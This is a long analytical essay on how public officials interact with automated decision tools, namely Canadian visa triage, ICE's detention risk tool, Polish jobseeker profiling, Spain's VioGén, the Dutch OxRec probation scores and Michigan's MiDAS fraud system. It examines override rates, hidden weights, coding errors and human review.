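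The assessment states that officers will not know the rules for sorting or automatic approvals and will not receive the system's analysis. This is close to the blind review of British benefit advances. However, Canadian officers who receive an application with its eligibility still undecided can presumably infer that the model did not approve it, but they cannot tell whether it came close to approval.

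This arrangement also requires unequal effort from officers, but in the applicant's favour. An officer who lets an automatic approval stand has no more work to do on eligibility, while one who wants to reverse it has to find a reason in the file. Some people who should not get a visa will probably benefit. The model doesn't recommend refusing the applicants it doesn't approve, so an officer who wants to approve them is not overriding it.

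The officer may still not see the whole application. Since 2018, IRCC staff have used a separate spreadsheet tool called Chinook, which condenses applications into short summaries. Immigration lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on these summaries and issued refusals so generic that they seemed unconnected to the applicant's evidence. IRCC says that Chinook is not an AI system and makes no decisions. But hiding the model's output from officers is of limited use if they rely instead on a summary that omits a relevant document.

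IRCC built its model as a decision tree, which sends each application down a series of branches, and the National Research Council praised it as transparent. The reviewers suggested trying more complex methods, but IRCC kept decision trees because they were easier to explain. But IRCC does not explain the trees to the officers, and the published assessment gives little detail about the features the trees use. The clarity seems to benefit only IRCC's own analysts and the reviewers it invited.

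The assessment put the system's overall impact at "moderate", the second of four levels, and its effect on people's rights and freedoms at "little to no impact". IRCC justified the lower rating partly by saying that only approvals are automatic. This is reasonable for refusals, but sorting can also affect how long people wait, because applicants the model doesn't quickly approve go through a slower process.

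Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. One traveller asked about a friend's refused transit visa. The refusal letter cited insufficient assets, although the friend had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others compared their waits with official processing times, which in one exchange had risen from about 210 days to over 390. A pregnant applicant was trying to work out whether a second refusal would harm her parents' chances of coming to help after the birth. People replied with guesses based on their own cases, such as that proof of property or a letter from an employer would help.

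The researchers draw on this to describe three gaps between the official account and applicants' experience. IRCC knows the criteria while applicants have to guess them, the same procedure affects people differently depending on their nationality, and the assessment overlooks how waiting affects families and jobs.

The posts are weaker evidence about the model than about visa decisions in general. Only about 5% of them, roughly 160, fell into the groups specific to visitor visas, and people who have been refused or are still waiting are more likely to post. Applicants rarely mentioned how the algorithm worked. If the assessment is right, an officer made every refusal that puzzled them, so the man with C$1,500 needed a better letter, not a published decision tree, to learn why his money was not enough.

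### The American tool that stopped recommending release

When Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone for possible deportation, it can often choose whether to detain or release them while the case goes on. It may require a bond, a sum the person forfeits by failing to appear, or release them on a promise to appear ("on recognizance"). Federal law requires ICE to decide each case individually, based on whether the person is likely to flee or is a danger to others.

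ICE had earlier set its priorities in words officers could read. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2017) describes a 2010 memo that put people with criminal convictions first, subdivided by the seriousness of their crimes, followed by recent illegal entrants and then people with earlier removal orders. In 2013 the agency introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, a computer tool that used facts about a person to recommend a custody decision.

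Officers enter the inputs themselves. The court papers in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* describe dozens of questions that can take 30 minutes or more to answer, covering matters such as family ties, time in the country and criminal history. The tool then makes a recommendation, which the officer can accept or override. Entering the answers shows the officer what went into the tool, but not how much each answer counted or which recommendations the tool can make.

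According to the plaintiffs' complaint in *Velesaca v. Decker*, as summarised by the federal court in New York, ICE's risk assessment tool could originally recommend release on recognizance, release on bond, detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. ICE allegedly removed the bond option in 2015 and release on recognizance in mid-2017, so the tool could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

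The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, confirmed that it had removed the "release" recommendation from the agency's risk assessment tool to comply with President Trump's executive order on ending "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. An ICE spokesman said officers could still override the tool.

Officers could still override the tool, but the meaning of an override had changed. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 30 of 100 people and detaining the rest, and officers agree in every case, so the override rate is zero. ICE then changes the tool to recommend detention for everyone. (The real tool could also refer cases to a supervisor, which this example leaves out.) If officers judge the next 100 people exactly as before, the override rate rises to 30%, although their judgment hasn't changed. If they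 instead follow every recommendation, the rate stays at zero and nobody is released. An agency that monitored only the override rate would see a problem when officers kept releasing people as before, but would notice nothing unusual if they stopped releasing anyone.

The change also removed the kind of protection from blame that Kentucky judges gained by following a bail recommendation. After 2017, an officer could no longer cite the tool's advice if someone they released later disappeared or committed a crime.

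### How many people ICE released

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had to sue to get ICE's records, then used them in a class action with the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group. According to Midpage's *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), a summary of the court's opinion, a researcher named Hausman analyzed the cases in which ICE's New York office could choose whether to release someone. The office released about 30–40% of these people in 2013 and 2014, and about 1–2% in 2018 and 2019. ACLU's *NYCLU Lawsuit*, the plaintiffs' announcement, gives a release rate of 3% for June 2017 to September 2019.

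The complaint, NYCLU (2020), says that the office effectively treated the tool's recommendation to detain as binding. It also says that when the tool referred a case to a supervisor, the supervisor would "almost inevitably" order detention.

The plaintiffs allege that at around the same time, the New York office adopted a blanket policy of refusing release, which makes it hard to say how much the tool contributed. Under such a policy, supervisors might have detained nearly everyone even if the tool had kept recommending release. Without the policy, officers and supervisors could have kept releasing people by overriding the tool or deciding the referred cases differently. ICE offices across the country used the same tool, so comparing their release rates before and after mid-2017 would isolate its effect better than the New York figures alone.

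*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of ICE's data, holds officers responsible. It describes the tool as an attempt to discourage them from detaining people who posed no danger and were unlikely to flee, and concludes that they "manipulated the risk tool by subjecting low-risk immigrants to blanket detention". If the officers were disregarding low scores because their office wanted detention, this is the opposite of automation bias. But once the tool could no longer recommend release, an officer who detained a low-risk person was following its recommendation while ignoring its risk estimate.

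ICE seems to have altered the risk estimate too. The ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* says that the agency changed the tool to rate many of the people it arrested as high risk automatically, however long they had lived in the country. Officers would find this change harder to notice than the missing release option. Anyone who used the tool before and after 2017 would eventually have wondered why it never recommended release, but a "high" rating looks the same whether it comes from the answers or from a setting that overrides them. Officers who joined later would also have had no earlier version to compare it with.

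The court granted a preliminary injunction against the New York office's practice in 2020. The plaintiffs later accused ICE of defying the court's orders, and they went back to court in March 2025. According to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), they said in their filing that between January 2024 and February 2025 the office had released one person, offered bond to none and detained 99.8%. One release at that rate implies about 500 people. Trump returned to office only in the last few weeks of this period, so release rates had not lastingly returned to their 2013 levels after the change of president in 2021. The figures do not show what the tool was recommending by then.

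### Changing the rule without changing the reviewer

ICE's change was deliberate, but an agency can also alter its officers' work by accident. Staff in Croydon told Bolt's inspectors that someone had once temporarily deleted one question from the visa streaming tool. Some applications that would have been rated green were rated amber, so officers had to spend time on extra checks, such as verifying documents or phoning employers. The staff noticed the mistake because it gave them more work. They might not have looked for a cause if it had turned amber applications green and reduced their work.

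Frequent changes to a tool can also lead officers to discount its ratings altogether. The Istanbul office updated its version more often than Croydon did, to reflect local conditions, and its staff seemed to have less confidence in the tool as a result. This is reasonable if they cannot tell whether a red rating means the same thing this month as it did last month. It could make them less likely to follow a rating, whether it is right or wrong.

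In Canada, the National Research Council endorsed retraining the visa model every three months. Because officers do not see the model's analysis, a new version cannot directly influence their decisions, but it can change which applications still need an officer to decide eligibility. If officers start refusing a larger share of those applications, the applicants may be weaker, the officers may be stricter, or the model may have become better at approving the easy cases.

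An agency can tell these explanations apart, without publishing the formula, by running the old and new versions on the same cases and counting how many results differ. For ICE in 2017, the comparison would have been simple because every recommendation to release would have changed. Officers would also have needed to know the date of the change, so that they did not mistake a new instruction for new information about the person in front of them.

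## Officials who enter the answers but cannot see the weights: Poland, Spain and Dutch probation

Like the ICE officers, officials in Poland, Spain and the Netherlands have used tools that score answers the officials enter themselves. They questioned an unemployed person, a woman reporting violence or a criminal suspect, filled in the form, and received a category without seeing how much each answer counted. They were better placed than the Dutch childcare reviewers because they could check the facts behind a score and knew which facts the form left out. But they could not tell whether the program combined those facts correctly, and in Dutch probation it combined them wrongly for about seven years.

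### Sorting unemployed people in Poland

In May 2014 the Polish labour ministry began dividing unemployed people into three categories, called profiles. A person's profile determined what help a job centre could offer, such as vocational training or an apprenticeship, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*.

Clerks assigned the profiles through a computer-based interview, which Niklas described in a 2018 article for HIIG, a Berlin research institute. The program took eight facts from the person's registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, and another 15 from the interview. Clerks had to pick from fixed answers to questions that sounded open-ended, with 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. Each entry was worth between 0 and 8 points, and the total decided the profile,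 according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights.

A clerk might interview a man who has back pain, cares for his mother and lives in a village without a bus, and have to enter one of these as his main obstacle. The choice might change his total by several points, but the clerk cannot know in which direction. The government kept the scoring rules secret, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* attributes them to "unknown experts". The rules helped determine each person's profile. Niklas reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and that people in the third could not join most programmes.

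Clerks could change a profile, but Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they changed fewer than one in a hundred. The group had gathered statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. The reasons given were a lack of time and a fear of having to justify the change, which meant explaining why the program's result was wrong without knowing how the program had reached it.

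Clerks were not necessarily happy with the other 99%. Labour office staff complained that they could not work effectively because each profile allowed only a fixed list of help. A clerk who wanted to offer someone a course outside that list would have had to change the person's category.

*How context matters* (2025), a study of Polish job centres, examines the conditions in which clerks work, including policy, office organisation, professional standards and the technology itself. Earlier research on officials who defer to computers focused on the limits of human thinking. Working conditions seem to explain an override rate below 1% better than automation bias alone, which would probably have left more overrides, because clerks met jobseekers face to face and must sometimes have seen that a profile was unsuitable.

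The unemployed had even less power to correct a mistake. Poland's constitutional court criticised the lack of legal rules for requesting a different profile. The only relevant provision allowed a job centre to set the profile again if the person's situation changed, so someone who was wrongly profiled from the start had no clear way to ask for a correction. The court also objected that people learned only during the interview what information the office wanted. After criticism from judges, campaigners and a human rights watchdog, the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

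### Rating the danger to women in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer makes inquiries and enters the findings in a form, and the system rates the risk of further violence from 0 ("not appreciated") to 4 ("extreme"). The officer then chooses protective measures. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, these include occasional discreet checks on the woman at the lowest ratings and an alarm button at the highest. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) reports that the number of active cases rose from 52,635 at the end of 2016 to 63,656 at the end of 2020.

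According to the same paper, the scale in the version it analysed measured the risk of any further violence, regardless of how serious or how soon, not the risk that the man would kill the woman. A low rating could therefore be right about the chance of another assault and still be a poor guide to how bad that assault might be. An officer could easily misunderstand what the rating measures, and knowing every question on the form would not reveal it.

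Lobna Hemid's case shows how much the form can leave out. She went to the police in Madrid in 2022 after her husband had beaten her, and told them that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer had to reduce her account of years of violence to answers to 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether he had used a weapon or shown controlling behaviour. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating and Hemid went home. Her husband later killed her, as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) recounts. A single death cannot show that the ratings are generally bad, since some people rated low will be killed even if the forecasts are excellent.

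Officers can manually raise a rating if they think the woman is in more danger than it indicates. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the Spanish algorithm-auditing foundation Eticas, gives the same figure, which may well come from the same study. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes the officers' behaviour as automation bias, because they mostly trusted the score despite warning signs. The 95% figure alone does not establish this, because it does not measure how many of the ratings were wrong.

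Letting officials raise a rating makes more sense here than in the British councils' checks on housing benefit, because a higher rating brings the woman more protection instead of more demands for proof. It also takes police time that another woman may need. But this power does little to help a woman like Hemid if officers treat the system's rating as final.

Eticas is the main outside critic of VioGén. It says it has offered the interior ministry a free, confidential internal audit several times since 2018, and that the ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation. The work took seven months, and the auditors had no access to the code, inputs, outputs or administrative data, according to their account in the AI Incident Database. They relied on public information and interviews with affected women and others. Of the women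 they interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and 35% knew their own risk score.

These interviews are good evidence that some women had bad experiences, but women who agree to speak to an auditor may not be typical. The auditors could not directly test the ratings' accuracy without the inputs and outputs. The ministry could settle much of the argument by giving them access to that data.

The defence of VioGén has been that its formula is simple and based on research. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of the system since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that it gives more weight to the items that studies have linked most closely to repeated violence, but he declined to disclose the formula. If the formula is as simple as claimed, officers could probably learn it easily, which is a better reason to show them the weights than to ask them to trust the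 result.

The Basque police are more open about their tool, the EPV-R. According to a chief inspector cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, it has 20 questions worth up to 48 points in total, with one point for some answers and up to three for those that better predict violence. The police include the results in their report to the judge, who may have to choose between that rating and a different view of the danger. An officer or judge who knows the points can at least see which answers produced a high total.

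### Seven years of wrong scores in Dutch probation

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders, including their risk of reoffending and what conditions might reduce it. From 2018, its staff had to complete the OxRec tool for everyone they advised on, and in 2023 and 2024 they completed it about 43,500 times a year. The justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the tool between January and October 2025. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published in February 2026, concluded that OxRec had never produced a correct prediction in Dutch use.

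Researchers at Oxford University developed OxRec from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch version has 13 questions, including ones about age, income, drug misuse and time in detention. Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total, which a formula turns into the probability of reoffending within one or two years. The adviser sees the percentages and a category. For reoffending of any kind within two years, below 30% is low, 30% to 49% is medium and 50% or more is high. The screen does not show the weights, although the developers have published them in a scientific journal.

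The inspectors compared the published formula with the probation service's code and found three errors. Programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people who had not been in prison, which made the scores too low for the first group and too high for the second. They had also classed people held for less than six months as non-prisoners, but because the formulas were swapped, this mistake happened to give those people the right one. Finally, the code gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

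The wrong drug weight shows how hard it is for an adviser to notice such errors. In a model of this type, the correct weight of 0.571 multiplies the rate of reoffending by about 1.77, and the wrong weight of 0.512 multiplies it by about 1.67. A drug user whose risk should have been 40% would get a score of about 38%, and nobody could detect that difference by interviewing them.

Other faults came from how the service had adapted the tool. The service had no data on severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the formula treated everyone as free of it and gave people with such an illness scores that were too low. To avoid discrimination, the service also stopped using each person's migration background and instead gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for being a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were migrants. If the original weights were right, this keeps the average score about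 right for a similar population but makes each individual's score wrong.

To estimate the damage, the inspectors ran the correct and the faulty versions on all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers.

| Category shown by the faulty version | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the correct version | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

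Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". That goes further than the simulation, in which inspectors counted each possible combination once. An 80-year-old woman with several years in prison for violence counted as much as a young man accused of theft. The 21% is a share of those combinations, so multiplying it by 43,500 would not give the number of real people who received the wrong category each year.

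The method may also have exaggerated how often the tool underestimated risk. The form has four answers for time in detention, and three of them cover people held for six months or more, whose scores the swap made too low. If the simulation used each answer equally often, three quarters of the simulated people had been held that long. This probably explains much of the inspectors' finding that the tool underestimated the general risk of reoffending in 75% of combinations. The probation service's real clients include many suspects and people who have never been in prison. For them, the swap made scores too high.

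Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, argued that the inspectorate had overstated the problem and told reporters that the errors arose when the tool was built into the Dutch software without the developers' involvement. In a simulation of 100,000 people, the developers found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). A realistic mix of people could well produce a smaller error than the inspectors' method. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a small average doesn't rule out large errors in individual scores. In the inspectors' own simulation, the underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and the overestimates 6.2, but the average error is only about two points if they offset each other.

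### What the advisers did with the score

Advisers collected information about a person's work, housing, attitude and other matters before they completed OxRec. The software then showed them the result and immediately asked for their final judgement. It also copied the result into the report for the court. The advisers were therefore open to anchoring on the score, unlike the Fribourg caseworkers, who made their own forecast first.

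The Dutch advisers' final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. The Polish and Spanish figures are higher, but they measure how often clerks and officers left the system's assigned category unchanged. The Dutch advisers gave their own judgement, which would sometimes have matched OxRec's category by chance. An earlier university study found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history most influenced the final judgement, and that OxRec had the most influence of all when the question was violence.

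Advisers who disagreed with OxRec had to give reasons. Their training material described the tool as only an aid, but a training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. OxRec's accuracy hardly justified this contrast. When its developers tested it on Dutch data, it scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. If one person who reoffended and one who did not were picked at random, OxRec would rate the first as riskier 68% of the time. The inspectorate calls this "limited", and the test did not include the programming errors.

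The podcast also suggested that when OxRec gives a rating of "low" and the adviser thinks "medium", the adviser could check whether the percentage is one or two points from the border and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. The inspectorate takes this as encouragement to adopt the tool's answer. The advice could also be sensible, because a score of 29% hardly conflicts with a judgement of "medium". But the adviser would need to know that the score was accurate to within a point or two, and it was not.

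Five advisers told the inspectors that they gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, and that using it left them less to think through and justify. They said the score could decide doubtful cases. Some added that they still had to explain their assessment fully and were free to depart from the score. Five advisers are too few to represent the whole service, but their account fits the university study.

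If advisers disagreed with OxRec in 22% of cases, they must have written reasons for doing so more than 9,000 times a year. Nobody seems to have used these reasons to detect a problem. As at the Allegheny hotline, staff may have corrected scores one at a time and missed the common cause. The swap should have left a pattern, with advisers tending to rate risk higher than OxRec did for former prisoners and lower for people who had not been in prison. The probation service could have looked for this pattern by sorting the disagreements by time in detention, without advisers needing to understand the formula.

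### The pause, and what nobody can reconstruct

The inspectorate told the probation service about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, later defended the delay in a written reply to a member of parliament, saying that the service needed time to prepare new working methods for its many staff (*Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). In December 2025, the service's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, still stated that there was "always meaningful human intervention" when staff used the tool.

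During the pause, advisers have relied on their own structured judgement, and a colleague has checked the result. The ministry wants the service to use OxRec again once the problems are fixed, and expected to report on progress in autumn 2026. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) also says that nobody can now establish whether the errors changed the advice, because all of it rested on human judgements that cannot be reconstructed. The probation service's director, Jessica Westerik, could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

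If the service kept the answers, it could recalculate the scores and count how many real people had been in the wrong category, although the ministry is right that a corrected score would not show what an adviser would have written. If advisers' judgements of similar people changed noticeably after the pause began in February 2026, OxRec had probably been influencing them. This comparison would be imperfect, because colleagues started checking the judgements at the same time.

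### Would seeing the weights have helped?

Seeing the inputs does allow officials some useful checks. A probation adviser with a psychotic client could see that the form had no question about severe mental illness, although a more general question about psychological problems might have led the adviser to think the tool covered it. A Spanish officer knows that the form does not record the tone of a threat. An official who sees a wrong answer on the screen can correct it.

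The inputs can also mislead someone who does not know what the weights were based on. The Swedish research used to calculate the weights counted people as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch form also counts volunteering and looking after children. The adviser answers correctly under the Dutch instructions, but the formula applies a weight calculated for a different definition. The Dutch and Swedish definitions differed for 11 of the 13 questions.

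Officials can also overestimate the effect of an input they dislike. Critics have objected since 2020 that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service says the score changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. An adviser who shares the critics' concern but cannot see the weight might discount a high risk score far too heavily for someone from a poor district. The small effect does not resolve the legal objection, because the inspectorate considers neighbourhood and income forbidden inputs unless the service can justify them, and if anything it makes the neighbourhood score harder to justify.

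The probation service's tools for male sex offenders allow a rough comparison because they show advisers the points for each answer. Advisers agreed with these tools slightly more often, in 82.1% of cases, so seeing the points did not obviously make them more sceptical. But there may have been fewer wrong scores to reject, because the inspectors found no programming errors in these tools and the advisers who use them take a course of about six months.

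These tools hide the probability behind the risk category. On one of them, the STATIC-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while on OxRec it starts at 50% for reoffending in general. An adviser who uses both might take "high" to mean the same thing each time. An adviser who sees the points but not the probability can tell what raised a score, but not how likely the person is to reoffend.

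Advisers might still have missed the programming errors if OxRec had shown its weights, because few people would notice 0.512 instead of 0.571. Publication helped because it gave the inspectors a correct version to compare with the code. Advisers would have been more likely to notice the swap by changing the answer about time in detention and checking the effect on the score.

### Changing an answer to change the score

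Trying out different answers is also the easiest way to manipulate a tool. Suppose an adviser thinks a client is a medium risk, but OxRec gives 28%, which is "low". The adviser could write a paragraph defending "medium", or could reconsider whether the client's drinking amounts to alcohol misuse, click "yes", and perhaps see the score pass 30%. They would not need to know the weights, because they could see from the new score whether the change was enough.

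The temptation to change answers to get a different score depends on how hard it is to disagree openly. It should have been strongest in Poland, where a clerk had to justify changing a profile but could choose among 22 descriptions of someone's main obstacle. A Dutch adviser can depart from OxRec in writing, and a Spanish officer can raise a rating by hand. But if a Spanish officer thinks a rating is too high and has no power to lower it, changing the answers may be the only option. Hidden weights make it slower to get the intended score this way, whereas a Basque officer who knows which questions carry three points could do it at the first attempt.

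It is hard to tell how often officials adjust answers to get the result they want, because the records do not distinguish adjusted answers from honest ones. Override figures miss the practice too, since a clerk who gets the desired profile this way has no need to override it. Some of the 99% of Polish profiles that clerks left unchanged could have been produced like this. The clearest evidence from Dutch probation is of the opposite pressure, with trainers encouraging advisers to fit their judgement to the score.

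An agency could look for steering by checking whether unusually many scores fall just above or below a threshold. It could also record changed answers, or ask a second official to fill in the form from the same file. A changed answer does not prove cheating, because people correct honest mistakes and some questions require judgement.

The inspectorate wants the probation service to retrain OxRec periodically, and notes that it could have used the data collected since 2018. Those data would include any answers that advisers had adjusted to get a more sensible score from a faulty formula. An adviser who did this might have protected a client from a bad score, but would also have made the fault harder to find and added false answers to the data used to train the next version.

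## Unemployment fraud flags in Michigan and California: error rates with and without human review

An official handled every case in the Polish, Spanish and Dutch systems, so there is little evidence of what the tools would have done alone. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, sometimes with staff involved and sometimes without. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed both kinds of finding, and reversed 85% of the findings made by computer alone and 44% of those in which staff had taken part.

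The difference is large enough to suggest that human involvement helped, but the two groups were not alike. An error rate of 44% is also high for findings that a person had supposedly reviewed.

### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million, searched records for discrepancies, such as an employer reporting wages for weeks in which someone had claimed benefits. It did not produce a risk score. Five claimants later sued the contractors and officials responsible, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government* describes what happened after MiDAS flagged a discrepancy.

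MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer if they had chosen online correspondence and 14 if they used paper. If no answer came, the system classified the person as having intentionally misled the agency. It stopped any current benefits and demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the person did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

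The form asked people whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. Someone who answered "no" to the first question could still get a fraud finding by ticking the wrong reason under the second, such as needing the money, according to a 2016 state audit quoted in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016). Fraud depends on intent, but MiDAS could not determine whether a person had meant to deceive anyone.

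The auditors examined 60 of the 60,324 fraud findings that the agency had issued by March 2015. In 46 of the 60, the claimant had not replied. The agency had not warned these people that it would treat silence as fraud. Many people accused under MiDAS had stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier and had little reason to check their online accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five who sued, missed a questionnaire that MiDAS posted to her account ten months after her benefits ended. The agency charged her $7,095 for the overpayment and a $28,380 penalty.

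### What counted as human involvement

The agency described the second group of cases in different ways. In January 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) referred to "involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant". By May the agency was referring to "some level of staff involvement", and in August to cases that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. The court papers show that staff could take part in a case without deciding anything, although the last description suggests a proper inquiry.

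A person could carry out any stage of a case except generating the questionnaire. The case screen showed who had completed each stage, or "batch" if the computer had. Agency employees opened both of Khadija Cole's cases, but the computer then moved each from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. Kristen Mendyk's cases moved just as fast, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions. It is unclear whether the agency's review counted cases like these as automated or as involving staff.

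Employees' names appeared beside almost every stage of Michelle Davison's case. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an old address, and a later notice came back as undeliverable. In December 2014 she phoned the agency about her online account and gave her new address. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January 2015 it issued a fraud finding because she had not answered it. She won a late appeal in 2017.

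Davison's case had the same result it would have had under MiDAS because staff could decide cases using the same "logic trees" as the computer. These were the agency's own rules, and under one of them an unanswered questionnaire counted as fraud. An examiner who applied that rule was following the agency's instructions. This differs from automation bias, in which a person trusts a doubtful output over other evidence.

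Michigan's examiners therefore had less hidden from them than the Dutch childcare reviewers did, because they could see the file and were applying the agency's own rules. Others in the agency may have understood less. Advocates at the University of Michigan's unemployment clinic wrote in a handout, which Gerdes reproduces, that agency representatives often admitted to claimants that they did not understand the computer's determinations. According to Government Technology, the consulting firm CSG reported in September 2014 that cases carried over from earlier systems made up 33% of the agency's workload and were more complicated, partly because of converted data.

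CSG had earlier advised the agency to have an examiner review every decision MiDAS recommended. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh for claimants. Under CSG's plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation, even to clear a claimant flagged for fraud. British immigration staff face a milder constraint, since they have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation.

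### The two error rates

The most often quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's first review, which covered cases the computer had decided alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that the agency re-examined 22,427 fraud findings and decided that 20,965 were not fraud. The agency then reviewed cases with staff involvement. It published interim results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and final figures for both groups in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

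| Results announced | Computer alone | Reversed | Staff involved | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 22,427 | 93% | – | – |
| May 2017 | – | – | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% | 22,589 | 44% |

The final figures are better for comparison because the agency reported them together and on the same basis, excluding findings that people had already appealed. If the first 22,427 cases are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the automated findings it added later. Over the same period, the group with staff involvement shrank from an expected 28,000 to 22,589. The agency may have moved some cases between the groups after a closer look, which would be another sign that the division between them was not firm.

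These percentages don't show that human involvement roughly halved the error rate, because both are calculated from fraud findings and leave out every flag that staff dismissed. Suppose MiDAS referred 1,000 flags to investigators and 850 were wrong, the same share as among the automated findings. If the investigators dismissed 732 of the wrong flags and none of the right ones, 118 of the remaining 268 findings (44%) would be wrong, and the investigators would have caught 86% of the computer's mistakes. If instead only 440 of the 1,000 flags were wrong and the investigators approved all 1,000, the error rate would still be 44%, but they would have caught no mistakes. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many flags staff dismissed and how many of those flags were right.

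The referred cases may have been stronger from the start. If the agency's January description is accurate, staff had been in contact with the claimants in these cases, whereas many automated findings were based on the claimant's failure to reply. A later reviewer who finds no reply in the file has no evidence of intent and must reverse the finding. A reply gives the reviewer evidence to weigh, and sometimes an admission. The gap between 85% and 44% could therefore partly reflect whether the claimant had replied, rather than whether staff or the automated system had made the decision. Comparing only cases in which the claimant had replied would remove much of this problem.

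The later reviewers might also have been more willing to overturn decisions made by MiDAS alone than those involving a colleague. By 2017 everyone at the agency knew that MiDAS was discredited, and it is harder to overrule someone who works in the same office.

Administrative judges from outside the agency review fraud findings when people appeal. They upheld 8% of these findings, compared with 21% of the agency's decisions in other disputes, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so 8% is not the share of all findings that were correct. The figure also combines findings made with and without staff involvement.

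In most of the reversals behind these figures, the agency concluded that the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, so "wrong" here refers mainly to the finding of intent. Fraud findings could also lack evidence even when agency staff were involved. In an older case that Gerdes describes, a bankruptcy judge found no record of who had examined Barrid Green's file or whether that person had considered Green's answers. After a full trial, though, the judge decided that Green had committed fraud.

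### Averaged wages, in Michigan and Australia

In the May 2017 results, 72% of the reversed findings with staff involvement were reversed because the agency had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. For example, someone who is out of work for six weeks and then makes $1,300 a week for the remaining seven earns $9,100 in the quarter, or $700 a week on average. The agency's records would show them earning $700 in each of the six weeks for which they had truthfully reported nothing. Khadija Cole's file shows the same amount, $733.45, for each of 13 weeks.

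CSG had recommended averaging when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. The federal labour department later disallowed averaging as proof that someone had worked in a given week. Excluding the cases reversed for this reason, the agency overturned about 20% of those it had reviewed by May. So most of the known errors in the human-handled group came from an agency policy, and an examiner who followed it would have made the same error however carefully they read the file. To avoid it, examiners needed weekly pay records and a reason to ask for them. Employers often failed to supply these records even during the review. The agency then reversed the finding, so some of the people it cleared may have been working.

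Another 15% of the reversals came from new information the agency got by contacting the claimant. The agency could presumably have gotten much of this earlier by phone.

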